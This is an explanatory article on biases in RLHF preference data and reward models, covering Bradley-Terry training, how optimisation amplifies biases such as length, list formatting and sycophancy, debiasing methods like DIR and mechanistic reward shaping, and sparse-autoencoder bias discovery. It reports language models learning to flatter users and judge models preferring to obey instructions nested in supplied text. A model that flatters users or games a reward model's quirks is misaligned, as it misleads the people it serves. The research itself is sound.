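# Discovering biases in preference data without labelling them in advance

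## Preference data, reward models and what counts as a bias

After training a language model to continue text and imitate good answers, developers of chat assistants tune it towards the answers that people prefer. The mainstream method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's choices between answers to score new ones. Reward models also learn patterns that their developers don't intend. If the answers that people chose also tended to be longer or more flattering, the reward model may come to reward length or flattery for its own sake. The best-specified remedies require developers to name each such bias and label every pair of answers for it. Bias discovery tries to find biases from the preference data or the reward model without a list drawn up beforehand.

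### How choices become a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a record of which response the annotator preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, so a recorded preference can depend on which contractor gave it. The annotator can also be a language model, which is then called a judge model. For example, GPT-4 graded the responses in UltraFeedback, a public dataset described in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024).

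The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. The developer removes the last layer, which predicts the next word, and puts in a small new one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. The data do not contain any such numbers, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

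The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is near zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the chosen response falls behind. Its slope with respect to the score difference, chosen minus rejected, is −(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice, so the pairs predicted worst change the model most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and Ouyang and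 colleagues had to set a zero point themselves before using the scores. The scores are fitted to predict the choices in the data, so they do not measure quality directly.

### A weight of 0.7 on lists

Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is a weighted sum of features of the response. One feature, "uses a list", is 1 if the response has a list and 0 if not, and its learned weight is 0.7. Two answers to the same question are equally accurate and complete, but one is in prose and the other is a list. Everything they share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the list scores 0.7 higher. Since σ(0.7) is about 0.67, the reward model predicts a 67% preference for the list. If the developer cares only about quality, the right prediction is 50%.

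Such a weight can come directly from the data. If annotators picked the list in 67% of otherwise equal pairs, a weight of 0.7 minimises the loss, because ln(0.67/0.33) is about 0.7. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data. In pairs where only one response had list-style structure, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. These pairs were not matched for quality, so the structured responses may have won partly because they were better.

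The weight also applies where a list makes no sense. In the simplified model, a list adds 0.7 to the score of a condolence letter, just as it does for assembly instructions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) similarly notes that if many of the better responses share a feature such as "high detail" or "polite tone", Bradley-Terry training can raise its weight everywhere. The weight can also outweigh quality, since a prose answer that is better by 0.5 on everything else still scores 0.2 below an answer with a list. This arithmetic gives the right idea of how a bias distorts scores, although actual reward models are not sums of a few named features and can score a list differently from one prompt to the next.

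### What happens under optimisation

The developer then uses the score to train the language model itself. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from where it started, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. In theory, the exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales. For the two answers above, this multiplies the odds of the list against the prose by e^(0.7/β). With even starting odds, the 0.7 difference in score leads to 67% lists if β is 1, and 99.9% if β is 0.1.

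Training does not always reach that optimum, but the direction of the shift holds quite generally. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the shift for any feature of a response. They show that a feature becomes more common when it is over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring responses, and that the shift shrinks towards zero if the starting model almost never or almost always produces the feature. On their account, optimisation amplifies a skew in the reward but does not create one, so anyone looking for the source has to examine the reward model and its data.

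A developer can get the same effect without further training by sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. If the reward model favours lists, and four drafts are equally good and each has a 50% chance of being a list, the highest-scoring one will be a list 94% of the time.

Some exaggeration would remain even with a perfect reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a reward model that exactly captures a 51-to-49 split of opinion. If the developer maximises the score with no KL penalty, the language model gives the majority's answer every time. The penalty usually prevents this, but it also makes the result depend on how likely the starting model was to give each answer. So a lopsided output does not by itself prove that the reward model is biased.

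### Bias, bias type and bias label

A **bias** is a feature of responses that raises or lowers the preference label or reward score even though the developer does not want it to. This definition is partly statistical, but it also depends on what the developer wants, which data may or may not be able to settle.

"Bias" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that most work on debiasing language models concerns prejudice about gender, race or age. Work on reward models instead deals with features such as response length.

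A **bias type** is a class of such features. Length, list formatting and agreement with the user (sycophancy) are familiar bias types.

A **bias label** is a value attached to a preference pair that says how its two responses differ on one bias type. For length, Li and colleagues use 1 if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and 0 otherwise. They label the comparison rather than the two lengths because an exact token count is very hard to predict from the reward model's internal representation. A bias label is different from the preference label, which records only which response won. Each bias type needs its own label for every pair, so 80,000 pairs and three bias types require 240,000 bias labels. A short program can compare word counts, but deciding which of two responses is more sycophantic takes a human reader or a judge model.

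### Where a bias comes from

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of probabilities:

P(prompt) · P(two responses | prompt) · P(label | prompt, two responses)

A bias can arise in how the responses were generated, how annotators chose between them, or what the reward model learned from the responses and the choices.

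How responses are generated determines what the data can show. If both responses in every pair use lists, the labels hold no information about whether annotators prefer lists. Generation can also make a harmless feature correlate with quality. Suppose each pair has one answer from a strong model, which uses lists 80% of the time, and one from a weak model, which uses them 40% of the time. Annotators always pick the strong model's answer, regardless of its form. Among the pairs with exactly one list, the answer with the list wins 86% of the time. The annotators have no bias towards lists, yet a reward model that judges quality imperfectly can lower its loss by giving lists higher scores. Movva and colleagues remark that a model can learn a feature even if the feature doesn't cause the preference.

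Annotators may really favour the feature, perhaps because they are in a hurry and take a tidy layout as a sign of care, or because they like being agreed with. Preferences also depend on who annotates. In the datasets that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared, people and GPT-4 both tended to prefer longer answers, bold text and lists, with GPT-4 usually showing the stronger preference. Only GPT-4 tended to prefer emojis and links.

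The reward model can add a bias that the labels do not support. Its internal representation comes from a language model, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) argues that it may pick up and amplify signals in that representation that are unrelated to preference. There is some evidence that reward models favour certain features more than their data justifies. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one of five features at a time, then compared people's choices with those of reward models on the resulting pairs. Averaged over the five, the exaggerated feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with the reward model's. The gap varied widely between features and was smallest for list structure. Li and colleagues found that a reward model's scores rose with response length (a correlation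 of 0.53) even though the preferred responses in its training pairs were shorter on average. That figure is weaker evidence, since longer responses in the test set may also have been better.

Analysing the preference data can uncover biases introduced during generation and annotation, but it will miss any that the reward model added. To catch the combined effect, one can analyse the reward model itself, though this doesn't show where the effect came from.

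### Noise and disagreement are different problems

Some labels are plain mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models random label noise as an annotator occasionally giving an arbitrary label, perhaps from fatigue or a misunderstanding. This noise does not favour any feature. If coin flips replace a fifth of the labels in the list example, the list's share of wins falls from 67% to about 64%, and a feature that stood at 50% stays there. The scores move closer together, and more data makes up for much of the damage.

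Collecting more preference data does not remove a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that errors tend to average out when they are independent and centred on a stable preference, while a persistent shift in one direction survives aggregation and can enter the reward. They propose that sustained stress may shift annotators' judgement in this way, but this is so far a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more noise, so the simple averaging argument is somewhat optimistic.

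Annotators can disagree without either side being wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found that annotators disagreed in over 30% of the examples. Most of the disagreements came from individual taste or from prompts that allowed more than one reading. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its own data. It counts a chosen response with a lower quality grade than the rejected one as an error, but not a difference of opinion about how good the two responses are.

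If annotators are evenly split over whether they prefer lists, the data show no overall preference, so the split is not a bias. A 67-to-33 split does show an overall preference, but it could reflect either a bias or the majority's sincere taste. This ambiguity is a problem in practice because verbosity and format, two standard examples of bias, are also among the things annotators most often disagree about.

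### Three positions

Researchers differ on how a developer should handle these biases. Some would name the known biases, label every preference pair for them and train the reward model to ignore them. Others would discover candidate bias types from the preference data or the reward model. Advocates of label-free debiasing would skip the naming and train the reward model to rely less on biases in general. Discovery can also be combined with labelling, because once a developer has discovered a bias type, they can label the pairs for it and remove it with the same methods used for length.

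## The case for naming and labelling the bias first

Naming a bias gives the developer a target and a way to check whether they have reached it. In the example of the two equally good answers, a developer who has named list formatting as a bias wants the reward model to predict 50%, not 67%. They can add a term to the training loss that pushes the prediction towards 50%, then test the trained reward model on new pairs of the same kind and measure how often the list wins. If it wins 52% of the time, the removal nearly worked, and if it wins 35% of the time, the removal went too far. A developer who hasn't named any bias may still see a benchmark score rise, but they can't tell from the score which bias has shrunk, or whether any has.

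Naming a bias also makes a value judgement explicit, because colleagues can see "lists" written into the loss function and dispute the decision to treat lists as a bias.

DIR ("debiasing via information optimization for reward models"), which Li and colleagues published in December 2025, is the fullest version of this plan. It also shows most clearly why the plan needs labels.

### Why DIR needs a label on every pair

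DIR starts from mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent. Let b be the bias label, and suppose it records which of two equally good answers is the list, with an even split between the two cases. If the reward model picks the list 67% of the time, its choice reveals about 0.085 bits about b, out of a possible 1. If it picks the list 50% of the time, its choice reveals nothing. DIR tries to

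maximise I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(predicted preference; b)

where I stands for mutual information and λ sets how much weight the removal of b gets. Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a large network, so Li and colleagues replace each with a bound.

For the preference term, the method uses a standard lower bound. Up to a constant, this bound equals the average log-probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded choices. Raising the bound is the same as lowering the Bradley-Terry loss, so this half of the objective is normal reward model training.

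The term for b takes more work. A reward model computes each score from a hidden state, the vector that the language model produces just before the final scoring layer. Whatever the predicted preference reveals about b must have passed through the hidden states of the two responses, so the prediction can't reveal more than they do. It is therefore enough to clear b out of the hidden states. To estimate how much of it is there, DIR adds a small two-layer classifier. Its input is Δh, the hidden state of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and its output q(b | Δh) is a probability for each value of b. For each pair i in a batch, training computes

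leak = log q(b_i | Δh_i) − average over all pairs j in the batch of log q(b_j | Δh_i)

The left part is high when the classifier predicts the pair's own label well. The right part scores the same prediction against the labels of the whole batch, which shows how well it would do by luck. Say half the pairs have b = 1. If the classifier gives 90% to the correct label every time, the leak is about 1.1, and if it can do no better than 50%, the leak is zero. The batch average estimates an upper bound on the mutual information, known as CLUB (contrastive log-ratio upper bound). The reward model then minimises

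Bradley-Terry loss + λ · average leak

Li and colleagues write the leak with a minus sign, which taken literally would reward it, but their text makes clear that training should minimize it.

Each batch first trains the classifier to predict b better, then trains the reward model to change its hidden states so that b is harder to predict. A poor classifier would detect no leak even if the hidden states plainly encoded length, so a small leak at the end means only that this particular classifier can't predict b from the hidden states. That is slightly weaker than saying that b is gone.

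DIR needs the label b to compute both the classifier's loss and the leak, so every item in its training data consists of a prompt, a chosen response, a rejected response and a value of b.

### Length, format and two biases at once

To test for length bias, Li and colleagues trained reward models on the Skywork preference data and evaluated them on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. DIR lowered the correlation between score and response length from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared. In terms of shared variance, this is a modest drop from 28% to 22%. The ideal correlation may not be zero, since length and quality may go together.

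A correlation taken across a whole benchmark can also mislead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correction can look good on a statistic that pools all prompts and still fail when the reward model has to choose among several answers to the same prompt. That choice is what matters when a developer trains a language model or picks the best of several drafts.

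The effect on trained language models is more encouraging. Li and colleagues used their reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged its accuracy over nine benchmarks. It scored 66.2% with DIR, 63.3% with the off-the-shelf Skywork reward model and 62.8% with no further training. On a set of open-ended questions, the DIR-trained model's answers averaged 679 tokens, against 754 for the baseline, and a judge model preferred them to the baseline's 54.3% of the time. Knowing that length is the problem is not enough, though, because a crude penalty can make the model worse. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for every unit of length gave an average accuracy of 61.4%, lower than with no further training.

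DIR can also reduce accuracy if λ is large. RM-Bench has an easy part, where the better answer also has the more attractive style, and a hard part, where the worse answer does. Increasing λ from 1 to 10 raised accuracy on the hard part from 47.9% to 64.4% but cut it on the easy part from 88.9% to 74.9%. Accuracy on RewardBench, another test set, also fell sharply. One would expect this if length is partly a clue to quality, because a reward model that can't use length loses the clue along with the bias. Li and colleagues chose λ = 1.

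The format experiment is easier to interpret because the bias was planted, so the correct result was known. Two kinds of biased pairs were added to about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback. In the first kind (0.7% of the training pairs), a response in bold type beat an identical one in plain type. In the second (1.4%), a list won only because of its format. These few pairs were enough to make an ordinary reward model prefer bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. With DIR, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%.

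| | Bold text wins | Lists win |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary training without the planted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% |
| Correlation penalty (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues) | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% |

On RewardBench, DIR's accuracy fell on one of the four subsets, from 98.3% to 93.0%, and rose on the other three by 6 to 9 points. But the reward model trained without the planted pairs did worse than the biased one on all four subsets, by up to 8 points. That is hard to explain, since the planted pairs contain no information about quality. If it comes from chance variation between training runs, then DIR's gains, which are of similar size, are uncertain too. The changes in the format win rates are far too large to come from such variation.

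DIR extends to several biases by adding a classifier and a weight for each. Li and colleagues tested this with length and sycophancy, setting both weights to 1. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 40% of their training examples, placing it in the chosen response in 70% of those examples and in the rejected response in the rest. To test for sycophancy, they added the phrase to the worse response of each test pair and measured how often the reward model still picked the better one. Ordinary training scored 82.6%. Removing sycophancy alone raised this to 88.6%, but removing both biases raised it to only 84.4%, less than a third of the gain. With the phrase in 80% of the training examples, removing both kept most of the gain, scoring 85.1% compared with 86.2% for removing sycophancy alone and 79.7% for ordinary training.

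Removing both biases together also made the removal of length less effective, although this interference was milder. In the 40% setting, the correlation with length was 0.481 after ordinary training, 0.424 after removing length alone and 0.445 after removing both. But the joint version had the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench in both settings. Two biases can therefore be handled together, though each is removed less completely than it would be alone. There is no comparable experiment with five or ten biases, where the developer would have as many weights to tune.

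### Older penalties

Several earlier methods also target a named bias in the loss. ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) penalises the correlation between reward and length, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues do the same for formatting. Shen and colleagues (2023) gave the reward model a second output that predicts length, so that the main output wouldn't have to represent length. Wang and colleagues (2025) push the distribution of scores to be the same at every value of an attribute such as length.

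Li and colleagues object that correlation only captures linear relationships. If a reward model scores answers of middling length above both very short and very long ones, the correlation can be zero even though length strongly affects the score. They also argue that matching whole distributions is too strict, because it can bring the scores of groups that differ in quality too close together.

The objection to correlations is right in principle, but it is unclear how much it matters in practice. In the format experiment, the correlation penalty removed the bias about as well as DIR did, presumably because a feature that is either present or absent leaves little room for a complicated relationship. DIR's length label records only which response is longer, so it omits some of the detail that mutual information could in theory use. All of these penalties, like DIR, require the attribute's value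 for each training response.

### Methods that need fewer labels

Three methods remove a named bias with much less labelling than the whole dataset would require.

Bharadwaj and colleagues add a small number of counterfactual pairs. They study five features, which are length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). To measure each bias on 100 questions, they rewrote answers to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. They compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

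To correct a bias, they first find existing training pairs in which neither response shows it. This requires labelling some of the original data, which they do by rule for length and with GPT-4o for structure, jargon and vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrites the rejected response to add the bias, and they label the original chosen response as better than this altered one. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per bias were enough to fine-tune an already trained reward model, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary examples mixed in.

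Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with RewardBench scores almost unchanged. But the average hides a split:

| Bias type | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

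Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The reward models initially favored lists about as often as people did, and favored sycophancy less often than people did, so there was no excess to remove for either. In such cases, training on the new pairs is likely to overshoot, because the biased response loses in every pair. This trains the reward model to penalize the feature, when the developer may only want it to have no effect on the score. Before using this method, a developer should check whether the reward model has the bias, and in which direction.

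Fein and colleagues don't retrain the reward model at all. They call their method mechanistic reward shaping. For length, they took grade-school maths questions and collected a short correct answer and a padded correct answer to each. They averaged the hidden states of the padded answers, subtracted the average for the short ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p in which the hidden states of long and short answers differ. At scoring time they remove that direction from every hidden state h:

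h_new = h − (p · h) p

The scoring layer then takes h_new as input. The component of h_new along p is zero for every response, so that component can no longer affect the comparison. A developer with several biases to remove can find a direction for each and remove them all together.

The method needs very few labelled examples. In one test with five reward models, Fein and colleagues found the length direction from 293 prompts and applied it to 512 others, with 64 candidate answers each. The average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Across the five models, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of that test set, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced a bias against answers that admit uncertainty and, for some of the models, a preference for options in certain positions.

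Removing a single direction from the reward model failed to fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues had a user suggest a wrong answer to questions that the reward models could otherwise get right, and the five models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction couldn't lower this figure without making the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or worse in some other way. The direction for "agrees with the user" apparently overlaps with directions the reward model needs. The method needs few resources, but the biases it has worked on so far are simple to describe and mostly simple to label too.

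Their length results also show why it helps to measure a named bias. An older reward model favoured padded answers, as expected. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, gave lower scores to correct answers for being long. If the developers had assumed that these models still favoured long answers and added another length penalty, they would have made the bias worse.

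Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, adjusted individual neurons in reward models. They chose five features that a program can measure: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of words that also occur in the prompt. On 500 examples, they looked for the neurons whose activity most closely tracked each feature. When scoring new responses, they held those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values so that they no longer differed between the two responses in a pair.

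The results depend heavily on the reward model. With GRM, a small model, the longer response won 54.9% of comparisons before the intervention and 51.7% after it. With the larger FsfairX, the figure didn't improve (63.2% before, 63.4% after), possibly because the tuning procedure had selected far fewer neurons. A plain length penalty lowered FsfairX's figure to 41.1%, so the model then favoured shorter responses. Shinoda and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work for biases beyond the five they studied.

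The three methods weaken the complaint about labelling, but they still require someone to name the bias first. Someone must already suspect a bias involving vagueness or padding before they can choose to make an answer vaguer or collect padded and unpadded answers.

### What a label costs

Some biases take more work to label than others. A program can label length exactly, and it can label bold text almost as easily by looking for the markers around it.

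A pattern match on the response will also find most lists, but it can't show whether the question called for one. Users often ask for lists, and a reward model trained to ignore all lists would ignore those too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled responses for list structure, they had GPT-4o decide both whether each response was a list and whether the question called for one.

Jargon, vagueness and sycophancy have to be labelled by a reader, usually a judge model, and the reader's mistakes carry over into training. DIR removes whatever the label tracks. If a judge model labels every warm answer as sycophantic, the reward model will learn to disregard warmth, and the final measurement will still show success because it relies on the same labels.

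Researchers often avoid needing a reader to label examples by building the bias into the data. If a program inserts "Yes, you are right." into responses, it can also label them correctly without human work. But real sycophancy takes many other forms, such as accepting a false premise in the question, and a reward model that has learned to ignore one phrase may still reward those. Fein and colleagues get closer to real sycophancy by choosing questions whose correct answers they already know and having the user propose an answer. This works for factual questions and multiple-choice tests, but not for requests for feedback on a poem or a business plan, where flattery is at least as much of a risk.

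DIR's best results therefore come from cases where the label was exact, either because a program could count the feature or because the researchers had planted it. It is still unclear how well DIR works with the noisier labels that natural sycophancy requires.

### The list is never complete

Most critics of this approach accept that labels work and object that a developer can only remove the biases on their list. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, compiled one such list by hand. They ran several judge models on existing tests, read through the mistakes and guessed what had misled the models. Then they tried each guess on further examples and kept the ones that reliably caused errors. Six bias types survived:

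- **Length:** a preference for longer responses regardless of quality.
- **Concreteness:** extra trust in responses with numbers, citations or technical terms.
- **Empty reference:** a preference for made-up content when the user has forgotten to include a text, over a response that asks for it.
- **Content continuation:** a preference for continuing the user's text over doing what the user asked with it.
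- **Nested instruction:** a preference for obeying a request that appears inside the text the user supplied.
- **Familiar knowledge:** a preference for well-known facts or sayings over a precise answer to the question.

Park and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive and that biases vary from model to model. All five works that this section draws on include length, but their lists otherwise overlap only in part, and together they name more than a dozen types of bias. Some of these biases are opposites. In *OffsetBias* the models overrate specific detail, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues found reward models that favoured vague generalities. Both findings can be true for different models and questions, so a list drawn up for one model may mislead the developer of another.

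Fixing the listed biases could also strengthen an unlisted one. Fein and colleagues warn that corrections aimed at a single bias tend to redirect it, because unwanted features are correlated with each other and with quality. Shinoda and colleagues may have seen a small example. When they used GRM to choose training data for a language model, the model's answers averaged 0.50 exclamation marks. When they added a length penalty to GRM, the answers got shorter and the average rose to 0.66. A developer watching only length would have missed this increase, though the evidence is weak because the test had only 80 prompts.

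*OffsetBias* shows how hard it is to correct biases even with a list of them. Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that displayed a chosen bias, but the answers were rarely difficult enough. They then planted errors instead, such as a false fact or an answer to a slightly different question, and relied on the writing model's natural polish to supply the biases. Training on about 8,500 such pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on their bias tests from 71.3% to 77.5%. Accuracy improved on length, continuation and nested instructions but fell on the other three types. Two of those declines were only one test case each, but accuracy on familiar knowledge fell from 11 of 12 cases to 7.

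Defenders of naming can reply that a partial list may be enough. The biases that researchers noticed first are likely to be among the largest and most common, so removing those toward length, formatting and sycophancy might prevent most of the harm even if dozens of minor ones remain. When someone identifies a new bias, the developer can add it to the list, then either label the data for it and train again or remove it from the finished reward model with a few hundred examples.

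This is a reasonable bet, but none of these experiments tests it. They measure one named bias at a time, often on pairs built to bring it out, so they don't show what share of a reward model's errors the named biases explain together. Measuring that share would require a large sample of ordinary cases in which a reward model disagrees with careful human judges, and a count of how many of those disagreements disappear once the known biases are removed. The reply also depends on the easiest biases to notice being the most harmful. That is plausible for length, which anyone can see, but less obvious for sycophancy, because successful flattery may not look like flattery to the person labelling the answer.

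## The case for discovering biases in the preference data

Movva and colleagues object to listing biases in advance because human feedback has many quirks that nobody would think to list. In Community Alignment, a public dataset of value-related conversations, they found that responses emphasising environmental sustainability won only about a third of the time, after allowing for length. They had not suspected this pattern, and few developers would have put it on a list. A list made for one dataset can also mislead a developer who uses it on another, because annotators in different datasets reward different and sometimes opposite things.

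The What's In My Human Feedback method starts from the data, without labelling biases in advance. It finds regular differences between paired responses, describes them in words and then measures which ones correlate with a response being preferred.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Movva and colleagues use an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers for each response. For every preference pair, they subtract one vector from the other:

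e_Δ = e_A − e_B

What the two responses have in common largely cancels, so e_Δ represents how they differ. But people can't interpret it, because none of its 1,536 numbers individually represents anything they could name.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites this vector as a combination of a few features. It has an encoder, which computes the features, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

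z = W_enc e_Δ + b_enc, keeping only the largest values and replacing the rest with zero

ê_Δ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z has 32 entries, one per feature, and an average of only four are non-zero per pair. The decoder has one direction for each feature and rebuilds the difference by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's value. Training adjusts the two matrices W and the two offsets b to minimize the average squared error, ‖e_Δ − ê_Δ‖².

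Only about four directions describe each pair, so a direction is most useful if it captures a difference that recurs in many pairs. One direction may come to represent lists versus prose, and another refusing versus complying. If response A is a helpful list and response B is a refusal in prose, the pair might get +0.8 on the first direction, −0.6 on the second and zero on most others. This training does not use the preference labels.

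*BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses a sparse autoencoder to find kinds of text on which one language model outperforms another, allows only zero or positive feature values. When Movva and colleagues tried this on response pairs, the network tended to learn each concept twice, once for response A and once for response B. They therefore allowed negative values too. A positive value means that A shows the feature more, a negative value means that B does, and zero means that neither does.

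Movva and colleagues also use only 32 features, whereas the autoencoder in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), which analyses a language model's internal activations, has 16,384. They argue that two responses to the same prompt differ in a fairly small number of ways, so a large set of features would mostly contain near-duplicates. When they increased the number from 32 to 128, the share that were both distinct and well described fell by about a quarter, and the features predicted preferences no better. But the number of distinct, well-described features still roughly tripled, and on Community Alignment it rose from 24 to 72. Thirty-two features therefore give a coarse summary of a dataset. A developer looking for rare biases would want more, but would have to read through more duplicates.

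### Putting the features into words

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues take five pairs on which its value is very high and ask GPT-5 what distinguishes the two responses. They repeat this with other examples to get five candidate descriptions. For each description, GPT-5-mini then reads 300 held-out pairs and marks which response fits it better, with +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. They keep the candidate with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

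On average, 19.6 of the 32 autoencoder features passed, compared with 12.7 of the individual embedding numbers and 4.9 of the principal components (the directions along which the pairs vary most). So the autoencoder makes the differences easier to describe.

The bar is low, however, because with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was 0.33. Two descriptions from the Reddit dataset show how loosely a description can fit its feature. Responses that gave a "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" won more often, while "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" won less often. The two features must differ in some way that the descriptions don't convey. Movva and colleagues treat a description as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before drawing conclusions.

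### Measurable and expressed preferences

A **measurable preference** is a feature that varies between the two responses in a pair. If a feature never varies this way, we can learn nothing about it from the labels. An **expressed preference** is a measurable preference that also predicts which response won.

The preferences a dataset can measure depend heavily on how its creators generated the responses. Annotators for two public datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's creators sampled responses from 21 language models, and those responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's creators had one model write four responses with "diverse values", and those differ more in content, for example in whether they recommend practical steps or a change of mindset. Comparing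 responses this way needs no labels, so a dataset's creators can do it before paying annotators and generate new responses if an important contrast is missing.

To find expressed preferences, Movva and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression for each feature j:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β_j · z_j + γ · ℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, z_j is the feature's value, and ℓ is the difference in word count between the two responses. Both z_j and ℓ are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient β_j measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning when length is held fixed. For example, a coefficient of −0.28 means an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the response's odds of winning by e^(−0.28), or about 0.76.

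Because of the length term, the method does specify one bias in advance. Controlling for length is optional, but without it, features that resemble length appear among the expressed preferences.

Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate, which is easier to read. It is the predicted probability that A wins when A shows the feature more, minus the probability that A wins when B shows it more. They shuffle which response is A, so a change of −34 percentage points means that the response that shows the feature more wins about 33% of the time.

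None of these figures shows that a feature caused the choice, because that requires a different kind of test. Each regression also includes only one feature besides length, so two features that often occur together can both get credit for the same effect.

### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, training a new autoencoder for each. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness may decide those labels and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their findings therefore don't cover cases such as wrong solutions being preferred because they look tidy. The table gives some of the features they found.

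| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | uses narrative prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
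| PRISM | won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | uses coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |

Some of these features, such as fluent language, are plainly part of what makes a response good. Others, such as Markdown formatting, were already on most lists of biases. It is reassuring that the method finds these features, but they don't show that it was necessary to discover biases from the data instead of listing them in advance.

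The refusals on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers, are more informative. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for refusal and found that typically one response declined a toxic request while the other produced unsafe content. Annotators overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Responses that avoided sexual content also lost more often (−14 points), after controlling for refusals. Other researchers had already noticed that training on LMArena data made models less safe, and this analysis links the problem to particular pairs.

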